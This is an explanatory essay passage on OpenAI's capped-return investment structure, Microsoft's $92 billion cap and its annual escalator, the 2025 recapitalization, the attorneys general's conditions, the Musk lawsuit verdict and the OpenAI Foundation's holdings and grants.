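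The $92 billion was almost certainly the most that Microsoft's contracts allowed before any yearly increase. The three limits in the table add up to exactly that amount, and a forecast based on expected sales would match it only by coincidence. Fortune (2023), which had seen documents for the 2023 deal, also reported that every investor had a cap and that Microsoft could make as much as $92 billion if OpenAI became extraordinarily successful. GeekWire and The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become ‘the next IBM’* both described the figure as a projection, and Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) called it a target.

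Smith may have shown the board this limit as the return Microsoft could hope for, which would make "target" partly accurate. Nadella confirmed the figures but testified that the return could just as easily have been zero.

It is less clear whether the $92 billion included Microsoft's original investment. The Decoder (2023) read Fortune's report as meaning $92 billion in profit plus the $13 billion Microsoft had put in. That would make the limit $105 billion, or about eight times the investment.

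According to the filing by Musk's lawyers, Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Nadella in November 2018 that OpenAI's new structure offered returns "capped at $500B." The same filing puts the cap on Microsoft's first $1 billion at 2,000 percent, or $20 billion, though Heath's article gives it as $500 billion. That would have been 500 times the investment, five times the highest multiple OpenAI announced. Scott was passing on what Altman had said at a dinner eight months before Microsoft invested. Altman may have been describing the total for all investors, or a plan that OpenAI later tightened.

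### Who would be paid first

The 2023 deal also set the order in which investors would receive profits. The first two stages below come from documents that Fortune saw, and the third comes from an earlier Fortune article (2023) that cited the news site Semafor. The terms were not final when that article appeared, but Musk's lawyers later gave the same shares for Microsoft and the nonprofit.

| Stage | Who receives the profits | When the stage ends |
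|---|---|---|
| 1 | Certain early investors | They have recovered their investment |
| 2 | Microsoft 75%, others 25% | Microsoft has recovered its $13 billion |
| 3 | Microsoft 49%, other investors 49%, the nonprofit 2% | Investors have reached their caps |
| 4 | The nonprofit 100% | No end |

Suppose the caps stay fixed and the first $13 billion counts toward Microsoft's $92 billion cap. Ignoring the small first stage, OpenAI has to make about $17 billion in profit for Microsoft to recover its investment. Microsoft then needs another $79 billion, which at 49 percent of profits requires a further $161 billion in profit. OpenAI would therefore have to distribute about $178 billion before Microsoft reached its cap. By then the nonprofit would have received about $3 billion.

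Musk's lawyers put the combined cap for all outside investors at $261 billion. According to documents reported by Fortune, venture capital firms that were buying shares from employees could receive up to $150 billion. Subtracting that and Microsoft's $92 billion leaves about $19 billion. The first investors' cap of 100 times their investment could account for most of this. Microsoft's $1 billion was 85 percent of what the limited partners had contributed in 2019, according to GeekWire, so the others had put in about $176 million, which would cap their returns at $17.6 billion.

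### A limit that rises by 20 percent a year

The footnotes to Smith's memo included an escalator that would raise the cap by 20 percent a year from 2025. After n increases, Microsoft's limit would be

$92 billion × 1.2^n.

The court filing is unclear about whether the annual increases applied to all three of Microsoft's investments or only to the $10 billion from 2023. If they applied to all three, Microsoft's total limit would be $110 billion after one increase, about $229 billion after five and about $570 billion after ten. If they applied only to the 2023 investment, the limit would be about $181 billion after five increases and $404 billion after ten.

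Even with very large profits, Microsoft might not have reached the limit. If the annual increase applied to the full $92 billion, the first increase would add $18.4 billion. At 49 percent of profits, Microsoft would receive that much only if OpenAI distributed almost $38 billion in a year. After five increases, the next one would add $46 billion, and OpenAI would have to distribute about $93 billion that year to keep the gap between Microsoft's payments and the limit from widening. Australian gas companies' exploration deductions could grow faster than their income in a similar way.

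The escalator would have cost the nonprofit most if OpenAI had become hugely profitable late. This example assumes that OpenAI distributes $1 trillion in profit, all of it after the number of cap increases shown, and that every outside investor's cap rises at the same rate.

| Yearly increases before the profits arrive | Limit for all outside investors | The nonprofit receives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $261 billion | $739 billion |
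| 5 | $649 billion | $351 billion |
| 10 | $1,616 billion | $20 billion |

With ten increases, the investors never reach their caps, so the nonprofit gets only its 2 percent.

The escalator also undid the gradual tightening of the caps. By 2033 a multiple of 6 would have grown to about 31, higher than Microsoft's original multiple of 20. An investor who put money in in 2023 and received the full amount in 2033 would have earned 41 percent a year, compared with 20 percent if the multiple had stayed at 6.

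There was a case for raising the cap over time, since the board could postpone payouts for as long as it liked. Raising it by about 10 percent a year would have compensated many investors for the delay. At 20 percent, an investor who expected to reach the cap eventually could gain by waiting.

### Comparing the caps with OpenAI's valuation

When OpenAI became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, Microsoft exchanged its capped interests for a stake of about 27 percent, which OpenAI valued at about $135 billion. That valuation exceeded both Microsoft's original limit of $92 billion and the $110 billion that limit would have reached after one increase, but it doesn't mean that Microsoft had already hit its cap.

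The $135 billion was an estimate of what Microsoft's shares would sell for. A share's price depends on all the money investors expect from it in future, with later payments counting for less. The cap limited the total that OpenAI could pay out, in dollars not adjusted for inflation. If Microsoft had been certain to receive a single payment of $110 billion in 2035, and required a return of 10 percent a year, the right to that payment would have been worth only about $42 billion in 2025.

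If the valuation was right, a fixed limit of $92 billion would therefore have cost Microsoft a lot. But the cap was set to rise, which makes the comparison much less certain. A payment of $570 billion in 2034, the cap after ten increases, would have been worth about $242 billion in 2025 when discounted at the same rate. Whether the rising cap would ever have limited Microsoft's returns depended on how quickly OpenAI's profits grew.

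The first investors' cap can be tested in a similar way. An investor's stake is worth 100 times the original price when

OpenAI's value = 100 × its value when the investor bought in ÷ the fraction of the stake that remains after dilution.

Dilution happens when a company issues new shares to other people, leaving each earlier investor with a smaller percentage of the company. OpenAI did not announce a valuation for the first round, so the table shows results for three possible valuations.

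| OpenAI's value when the investor bought in | Value needed without dilution | Value needed if dilution halves the stake |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $100 billion | $200 billion |
| $3 billion | $300 billion | $600 billion |
| $5 billion | $500 billion | $1,000 billion |

The October 2025 deal implied that OpenAI was worth $500 billion, and by May 2026 its valuation was $852 billion. By then, the first investors' stakes would have been worth more than 100 times what they put in, on paper, unless they bought in at a high price or were heavily diluted. The 100-times cap sounded almost limitless in 2019, but it could have limited their returns if OpenAI's profits ever justified those valuations.

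But OpenAI hadn't yet made the profits to pay Microsoft anything close to $92 billion. Its revenue, before paying for computers and staff, was $2 billion in 2023 and a little over $20 billion in 2025. Nadella was not aware of any grants or research by the nonprofit, or of any full-time employees there before March 2026.

### What Microsoft wanted from OpenAI

The cap did not deter Microsoft. In July 2019 its finance chief, Amy Hood, told Nadella and other executives that the cap was larger than 90 percent of public companies. She doubted that it was "terribly constraining" or "terribly altruistic." If OpenAI succeeded, she expected Microsoft to make far more from selling computing to OpenAI through Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, than from any capped return.

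Microsoft also had strategic reasons to invest. In an email with the subject *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019), Scott wrote that the ambition of OpenAI and Google's AI laboratories was driving the design of chips and data centers. Nadella replied that this explained why Microsoft should do the deal. Scott and Hood then told the board that Microsoft was struggling to match Google and needed a demanding AI customer to show it what Azure should become. By April 2022 Nadella was worried that Microsoft would become like IBM, which had let Microsoft, then a small supplier, take over the most valuable part of the personal computer business.

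Musk's lawyers chose many of these documents to support a case against Microsoft, so they are a selective record. But Hood wrote before the investment, when there was no lawsuit to prepare for, and later events supported the prediction about Azure. Microsoft received more than $30 billion in revenue related to OpenAI between 2023 and 2025, according to a report by The Information cited by GeekWire. This includes server rentals, sales of Microsoft's Copilot products and a share of OpenAI's revenue. Much of it was not profit, because Microsoft had to spend heavily to earn it. Wetter put Microsoft's total spending on OpenAI, including data centers, at more than $100 billion.

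A customer's payments for computing are not a return on an investor's capital, so an investor that is also a supplier can earn money from a capped company without using up its cap, as some American insurers do through the pharmacies they own. There is no evidence that Microsoft overcharged OpenAI to get around the limit, and it was so far from reaching its cap that it had no need to.

By 2023, though, Microsoft apparently thought the cap might matter, because it had little reason to want an escalator if it was sure OpenAI would never earn enough to reach the $92 billion limit. The lower multiple on its newer investments may have made the limit seem closer than in 2019, or Microsoft may have wanted protection in case of a very unlikely success.

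Microsoft also used the cap to defend itself when American and European regulators were examining whether its partnership with OpenAI harmed competition. Semafor reported that Microsoft argued it did not own part of OpenAI and only had a right to capped profits.

### Pressure to make money

In 2019 OpenAI said it was focusing on developing new AI technologies, not commercial products. It hoped to work out how to earn a return only after creating safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), but it became a commercial business much sooner. OpenAI defines AGI as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

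According to the filing by Musk's lawyers, Microsoft's board approved a $2 billion investment in OpenAI in 2019, but Microsoft invested only half of that, hoping the smaller sum would push OpenAI to sell products. In 2021 Altman wrote to Microsoft that OpenAI wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can" and hoped it would invest again soon. The next year, OpenAI set a revenue target of $100 million. Mira Murati, then an OpenAI executive, testified that Altman had called the target important for keeping Microsoft's investments coming. OpenAI hired more salespeople and expanded its work for businesses.

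After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Nadella asked Altman when OpenAI would start charging for it and said that sooner was better. The paid version followed in February 2023. OpenAI's revenue then grew about tenfold in two years.

None of this is surprising, because Microsoft was so far below its cap. A cap set at a fixed multiple of the investment can make investors impatient, but an uncapped investor worried about Google would also have pressed for sales. Altman's promise of quick profits may have been just a way to raise more money.

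The for-profit arm helped OpenAI grow, because a nonprofit relying on donations could not have raised $13 billion from Microsoft. It would probably have attracted at least as much money without a cap. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that many potential investors in its recent rounds had declined because its structure did not offer ordinary shares.

The emails and testimony from the trial contain no clear example of OpenAI passing up a profitable product or risky plan because its investors had little more to gain. Showing that the caps had restrained the company would require such an example.

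### The firing of Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board fired Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft had invested $13 billion but had no board seat, and it learned of the decision only minutes before Altman did. In most venture-backed companies, the largest investor would have had a say in whether to fire the chief executive.

The board could fire Altman because the nonprofit controlled the company. Fortune (2023) reported that the nonprofit had full governance rights and that none of its directors could hold a financial interest in OpenAI. The same board could have fired him even if investors' returns had been uncapped. If investors had elected the board, a cap of $92 billion would not have stopped them from protecting a chief executive they liked.

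The directors' complaints had little to do with investors' returns either. Tasha McCauley, one of the directors who voted to remove Altman, testified that he had failed to tell the board about ChatGPT before its release and had misrepresented whether a new model needed a safety review.

Altman returned within five days of his dismissal. Most of OpenAI's employees supported him, and Microsoft had offered to hire them. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's operations chief, estimated that paying employees for their shares would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion including those of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted for the dismissal. OpenAI denies that employees backed Altman for the money and says there is no evidence for it. Many may have trusted Altman or feared, as Sutskever came to, that the company would collapse. But their stakes were large even with the caps. A much lower cap on employees'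 interests would have left them with less to lose if the board had refused to reinstate him, but it would also have made them harder to hire.

The nonprofit's control was limited. Limited partners who had contributed most of the capital had to approve changes to OpenAI's structure and payouts to partners, which gave Microsoft an effective veto. Wetter testified that Microsoft had never refused a request. The board could remove a chief executive without asking Microsoft, but it would have needed Microsoft's consent to tighten or replace the caps.

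## How OpenAI's caps were removed and what replaced them

OpenAI ended its caps on October 28, 2025, through a recapitalization, an exchange of one set of claims on a company for another. Investors and employees swapped their capped interests for ordinary shares. The nonprofit gave up its claim to everything above the caps and received about 26 percent of the company. The nonprofit will probably do better under the new terms if OpenAI is moderately successful, but much worse if OpenAI becomes as rich as its founders once predicted.

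### Money that depended on a new structure

When OpenAI chose capped returns in 2019, it expected to need about $10 billion to build AGI. By December 2024, large companies were investing hundreds of billions in AI, and OpenAI (2024) wrote that investors at this scale "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness."

Investors had already written this demand into their contracts. Not For Private Gain (2025), a coalition of former OpenAI employees, academics and nonprofit groups, quotes a court filing in which OpenAI described the terms of its latest funding rounds. Under those terms, investors could withhold promised money or take back what they had invested, with interest, if OpenAI failed to simplify its capital structure. In Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*, the journalist Garrison Lovely put the sum they could reclaim at $26.6 billion.

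These conditions show that investors disliked the structure, but OpenAI had agreed to them. OpenAI made the old structure very expensive to keep by taking billions that it would have to repay unless it changed that structure. The coalition asked state officials to find out whether OpenAI's board had formally approved such terms.

### The plan of December 2024 and the reversal of May 2025

Under the December plan, the for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation (PBC) and run the business without the nonprofit's control. The nonprofit would hold shares and pay for charitable work in health care, education and science. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024), Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of AI policy, worried that a well-funded nonprofit would give the rest of the company too much freedom to become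 a "normal company."

The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI is based, and Delaware, where it is registered, oversee charities and could have tried to block the plan. In April 2025 the coalition Not For Private Gain asked them to do so in an open letter that listed six safeguards at risk. Signers included the economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. The table shows what happened to each safeguard in the final deal, based on a comparison in the coalition's later *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025).

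| Safeguard | 2019–2025 | December 2024 plan | Final deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| Attorneys general can enforce the mission | Yes | No | Through the nonprofit's powers and the conditions of the deal |
| Caps on investors' returns | Yes | Not mentioned | No |
| Most directors are independent | Yes | No requirement | Yes |
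| The nonprofit governs any AGI | Yes | No | No |
| OpenAI will stop competing with a safety-conscious project that is close to AGI, and help it | Yes | No by default | Yes, but not in the company's certificate of incorporation |

The letter argued that no price could make up for losing control, because the nonprofit could not use the money to buy as much influence over AGI elsewhere. It compared the plan to a nuclear safety charity selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good causes. This is a strong argument about control, but it doesn't extend to the caps, because the nonprofit's right to returns above them was a financial claim that some sum of money could in principle replace.

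On May 5, 2025, after talks with both attorneys general, OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. But in an accompanying letter, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI was moving to a structure "where everyone has stock," which meant removing the caps.

In a second letter (2025), Not For Private Gain objected that the nonprofit's control of the new company would be weaker than it sounded. The nonprofit could choose and replace the directors, but the law would still require any directors to balance the mission with shareholders' interests. The group added that there was no reported case of shareholders enforcing a Delaware company's public benefit in more than a decade. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen said in Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) that the plan mostly kept an arrangement that had already failed to protect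 the mission.

### Whether the caps kept investors away

Altman wrote in his letter that capped profits had made sense when one AI effort looked likely to dominate, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies." He seems to assume that competition will stop any single company from making extreme profits. Lovely replied that the caps would then be irrelevant, so investors would have no reason to fight them.

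Lovely identifies a problem with the argument, because removing a cap takes from the nonprofit whatever it gives to investors. If there is a 2 percent chance of $5 trillion in profits above the caps, removing the caps moves $100 billion in expected value from the nonprofit to investors. So Altman can't consistently argue that the caps cost investors a lot and that the nonprofit lost little when they ended.

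The argument is stronger if investors disliked the structure's complexity rather than the limit itself. Altman told reporters that a PBC would be "a more understandable structure" and that easier access to capital would help OpenAI buy other companies, according to Fortune (2025). Capped interests are hard to value. The value of Microsoft's depended on three different multiples, a yearly increase and the order in which OpenAI paid its investors. OpenAI told California's attorney general that employees also lacked "easy-to-understand equity," while Meta and Google were planning to spend up to $65 billion and $75 billion on AI that year. But OpenAI could have simplified the structure and kept a limit, for example by selling one class of shares with one published cap. OpenAI didn't discuss that option in its announcements of December 2024 and May 2025.

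Luigi Zingales, a University of Chicago finance professor who signed the April letter, denied that the caps were an obstacle for OpenAI. He argued, in a passage quoted by Obsolete, that a cap of 100 times the investment "does not really constrain its ability to raise funds." That is reasonable for a cap of 100. Ignoring dilution, someone who invested at OpenAI's April 2025 valuation of $300 billion would reach such a cap only at $30 trillion. But only the first investors had that cap. With the six-times cap that Microsoft accepted in 2023, the same investor would reach the limit at $1.8 trillion, not far above the valuation at which Anthropic went public in 2026.

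The price of removing the caps is better evidence of what investors expected. Apart from its claim above the caps, the nonprofit had a stake of about 2 percent, and the recapitalization gave it 26 percent. At OpenAI's value of about $500 billion, the extra 24 percentage points were worth about $120 billion. Investors and employees would probably not have given up that much if they thought OpenAI could never reach the caps. But they also got other things for the $120 billion, including simpler shares, an easier route to the stock market and the attorneys general's consent.

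Investors seem to have cared more about the caps than about control. The nonprofit kept its power to appoint the board, but SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, still approved the remaining $22.5 billion of its investment when the deal went through.

### What the nonprofit and Microsoft received

According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, had a 26 percent stake worth about $130 billion when the deal closed. Microsoft received about 27 percent, and employees and other investors hold the other 47 percent. In January 2025, a newspaper reported that the nonprofit's stake might be worth about $30 billion, which *Not For Private Gain* calculates was 9 to 19 percent of the company. Bargaining, or OpenAI's rising value, considerably improved the nonprofit's position between that report and the closing.

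The foundation also has a warrant, a right to buy more shares at a set price. It pays off only if OpenAI's share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years, which requires growth of about 16.6 percent a year. The further the price is above that level, the more shares the foundation receives. OpenAI did not say how many shares the warrant covers.

Lovely cites a report by The Information that the foundation could receive shares worth hundreds of billions of dollars if OpenAI reached $5 trillion, ten times its value at the recapitalization. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's description of the warrant. If the foundation has to pay ten times the original price for each share, the warrant is worth nothing when the shares first reach that price. Either the foundation can buy at a lower price or the report is mistaken.

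Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant gives the nonprofit a reason to favor speed over caution. The old claim had a similar fault, since it paid out only if OpenAI became extremely profitable, and the yearly increase in the caps made delay costly. But the old claim had no deadline, whereas the warrant pays nothing if OpenAI's share price is nine times higher in year 15 and eleven times higher in year 16.

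Microsoft also had the power to block the deal, and it negotiated new terms. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that Microsoft can use OpenAI's models through 2032, including any AGI. Under the earlier contract, Microsoft would have lost access once OpenAI declared that it had built AGI, which also limited what an investor could take. OpenAI agreed to spend $250 billion on Microsoft's cloud computing. That is almost three times Microsoft's original cap, though much of it will not be profit. In exchange, Microsoft gave up its right to be the first supplier OpenAI approaches for computing.

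### When the caps would have been worth more

The table compares what the nonprofit would get under the old and new terms if a buyer paid cash for all of OpenAI and the owners divided the price. As before, the outside investors' caps total $261 billion originally and $1,616 billion after ten yearly increases, and the nonprofit gets 2 percent until investors reach their caps and everything after that. The last column leaves out the warrant.

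| Sale price | Original caps | Caps after ten increases | 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $239 billion | $10 billion | $130 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1,739 billion | $384 billion | $520 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9,739 billion | $8,384 billion | $2,600 billion |

If V is the sale price and C is the total of the caps, the old and new terms give the nonprofit the same amount when

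V − C = 0.26 × V, so V = C / 0.74.

With the original caps, the two are equal at about $353 billion, less than OpenAI was worth at the recapitalization. After ten increases to the caps, they are equal at about $2.2 trillion.

These figures make the old terms look better than they were because they leave out employees' interests and the most recent investors. If the $26.6 billion that investors could reclaim had come with a cap of six times, it would have added about $160 billion to the original caps and moved the break-even price to about $570 billion. OpenAI would also have needed to keep raising money, and another $100 billion at the same multiple would have added $600 billion to the caps.

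The old terms were still much better for the nonprofit if OpenAI became extremely valuable. Suppose that, after ten increases in the caps, OpenAI sells for either $500 billion or $10 trillion. The new shares are worth $120 billion more to the nonprofit than its old claim at the lower price and about $5.8 trillion less at the higher one. The old claim has the higher expected value if the chance of the $10 trillion sale is more than about 2 percent. A warrant that paid the nonprofit $1 trillion at the higher price would raise that threshold only to about 2.4 percent.

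In an even more extreme case, Lovely values OpenAI at $30.9 trillion, using assumptions from the economist Anton Korinek's estimate of what AGI might be worth to the world. Microsoft would receive less than 1 percent of that under its original cap, and about 2 percent after ten increases to the cap. Its new stake would be worth about $8.3 trillion. The valuation is highly speculative, but OpenAI created the caps for outcomes like this one. In 2019 its president, Greg Brockman, wrote that if OpenAI succeeded, "all but a fraction" of the value would go back to the world.

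Before the deal closed, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that a fair price would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the company. He argued partly that control alone was worth 20 to 40 percent of the company's value. This point applies less to the final deal than to the December plan, because the nonprofit kept much of its control. His other point, that the nonprofit sold its claim on extreme profits too cheaply, still applies.

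However, the nonprofit had held that claim for six years and had little to spend. Even now, the old terms might not pay it much for a long time. OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year in November 2026, before costs, and had not grown in two months, according to a report that appears alongside EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Investors would have had to receive hundreds of billions in profit before the nonprofit got more than its small share. Owning shares lets the nonprofit raise money earlier by selling some.

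### What the attorneys general required

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, investigated OpenAI's plans for a year and a half, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025). Bonta and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, then agreed not to object to the recapitalization if OpenAI met 20 conditions. California's conditions are in his office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The conditions that critics and reporters have described concern safety, control and oversight, and none of them limits what investors can earn.

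The most important condition is that the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when making safety and security decisions.

Suppose a new model would earn $5 billion, but OpenAI's safety staff think it could help people make weapons. Another PBC's directors could weigh the $5 billion against the danger, but OpenAI's directors aren't allowed to count it as a benefit to shareholders. They could still argue that the money would pay for safer AI, or that waiting would let a less careful rival take the lead, because those are claims about the mission. The rule limits the reasons directors can give, so it may change fewer decisions than it appears to. It also doesn't clearly cover other decisions where profit and the mission may conflict, such as lobbying against regulation.

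The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require OpenAI to make a model safer or halt its release, even if the model meets the company's own risk standards. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, can attend all meetings of the company's board (Delaware News, 2025). The foundation also has access to the company's research, models and employees.

At first, Kolter was the only foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. The attorneys general required a second within a year. Most of the foundation's directors would still be judging a board they belong to, which weakens the foundation's power to appoint and remove the company's directors. Not For Private Gain also points out that the company's board decides which of its members count as independent. Lovely notes that three directors whom OpenAI calls independent run businesses that use its products or could gain from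 its growth.

Shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If every share has one vote, the other shareholders could outvote the foundation, which holds 26 percent, but only if about 90 percent of the remaining shares voted together. The foundation would then choose the replacements.

The conditions also give public officials a continuing role, whereas only shareholders can sue an ordinary PBC for neglecting its mission. Senior executives must be available to meet with the attorneys general's offices every quarter, and members of a foundation committee must be available twice a year. OpenAI must give 21 days' notice of any transaction that would reduce the foundation's rights, and it pays for experts the attorneys general hire to examine the transaction. If the safety committee allowed the release of a dangerous model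 for commercial reasons, the attorneys general could go to court. How much this protects the public depends on whether they are willing to challenge one of the largest companies in their states.

### The verdict in Musk's lawsuit

Musk's lawsuit could have undone the deal. He sought $150 billion for a charitable trust and an end to OpenAI's for-profit structure. On May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, nine jurors rejected his claims (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

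The jury found that Musk had sued after the three-year deadline. Its verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment because they were filed too late. The claim against Microsoft failed too. The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had broken a promise to donors, or whether the nonprofit received enough for its right to returns above the caps. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult, because whether Musk had missed the deadline was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's finding.

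### The foundation a year later

At the end of 2025 the foundation held about $140.2 billion in OpenAI shares and rights to shares worth another $26.8 billion, according to a tax filing that The New York Times obtained and Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) describes. The $167 billion total made it the largest US charity by assets. At OpenAI's 2026 valuation of $852 billion, a 26 percent stake would be worth about $222 billion before any dilution.

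The rights are probably the warrant. If so, the filing gives a rough idea of its possible payoff. An investor who requires 10 percent a year would pay $26.8 billion for the warrant only if its average payoff after 15 years were about $112 billion. If the warrant had a one in ten chance of paying anything, its payoff in those cases would have to average about $1.1 trillion. That would add a lot to the foundation's wealth, but in the $10 trillion example the foundation would still have far less than the caps would have given it.

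The foundation has given away very little of its wealth. It began 2025 with about $14 million and made about $41 million in grants that year to more than 200 organizations. The grants equaled about 0.025 percent of what it held that December, although it had owned the shares for only two months by then. According to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*, by early December 2026 the foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over the previous eight months and had paid out several hundred million dollars.

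When the recapitalization closed, *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) announced a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and protecting society from the risks of AI, but gave no timetable. If the foundation keeps approving grants at its recent rate, it will take almost 17 years to approve the full amount.

Critics also doubt that the foundation can act independently of the company, and the Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that some nonprofit advocates worry about how closely the two are tied. The conflict of interest is sharpest when the foundation pays for research on AI risks. If a $10 million study found a danger in OpenAI's models and the company's value fell by 1 percent, the foundation's shares would lose about $1.4 billion. When California announced its agreement, OpenAI did not answer a request for details on how it would protect the foundation's independence, according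 to LAist.

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed the 20 conditions and again called the rule on safety decisions crucial. The year before, the coalition had listed signs that would show whether OpenAI took its new structure seriously, including an independent chief executive for the foundation, full-time staff for the safety committee and publication of the warrant's terms. These tests are useful because they can be applied before a dangerous model appears. But a well-staffed committee could still approve everything, so records of its decisions would be better evidence.

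OpenAI also announced in June 2026 that it had filed confidentially for a public offering, though it had not decided on the timing and might wait a while, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. An offering would make it much harder to bring the caps back. New shareholders would have paid a price based on uncapped profits, so a later cap would take money from people who had never agreed to one. Buyers of Victorian gas shares had a similar complaint about compulsory auctions.
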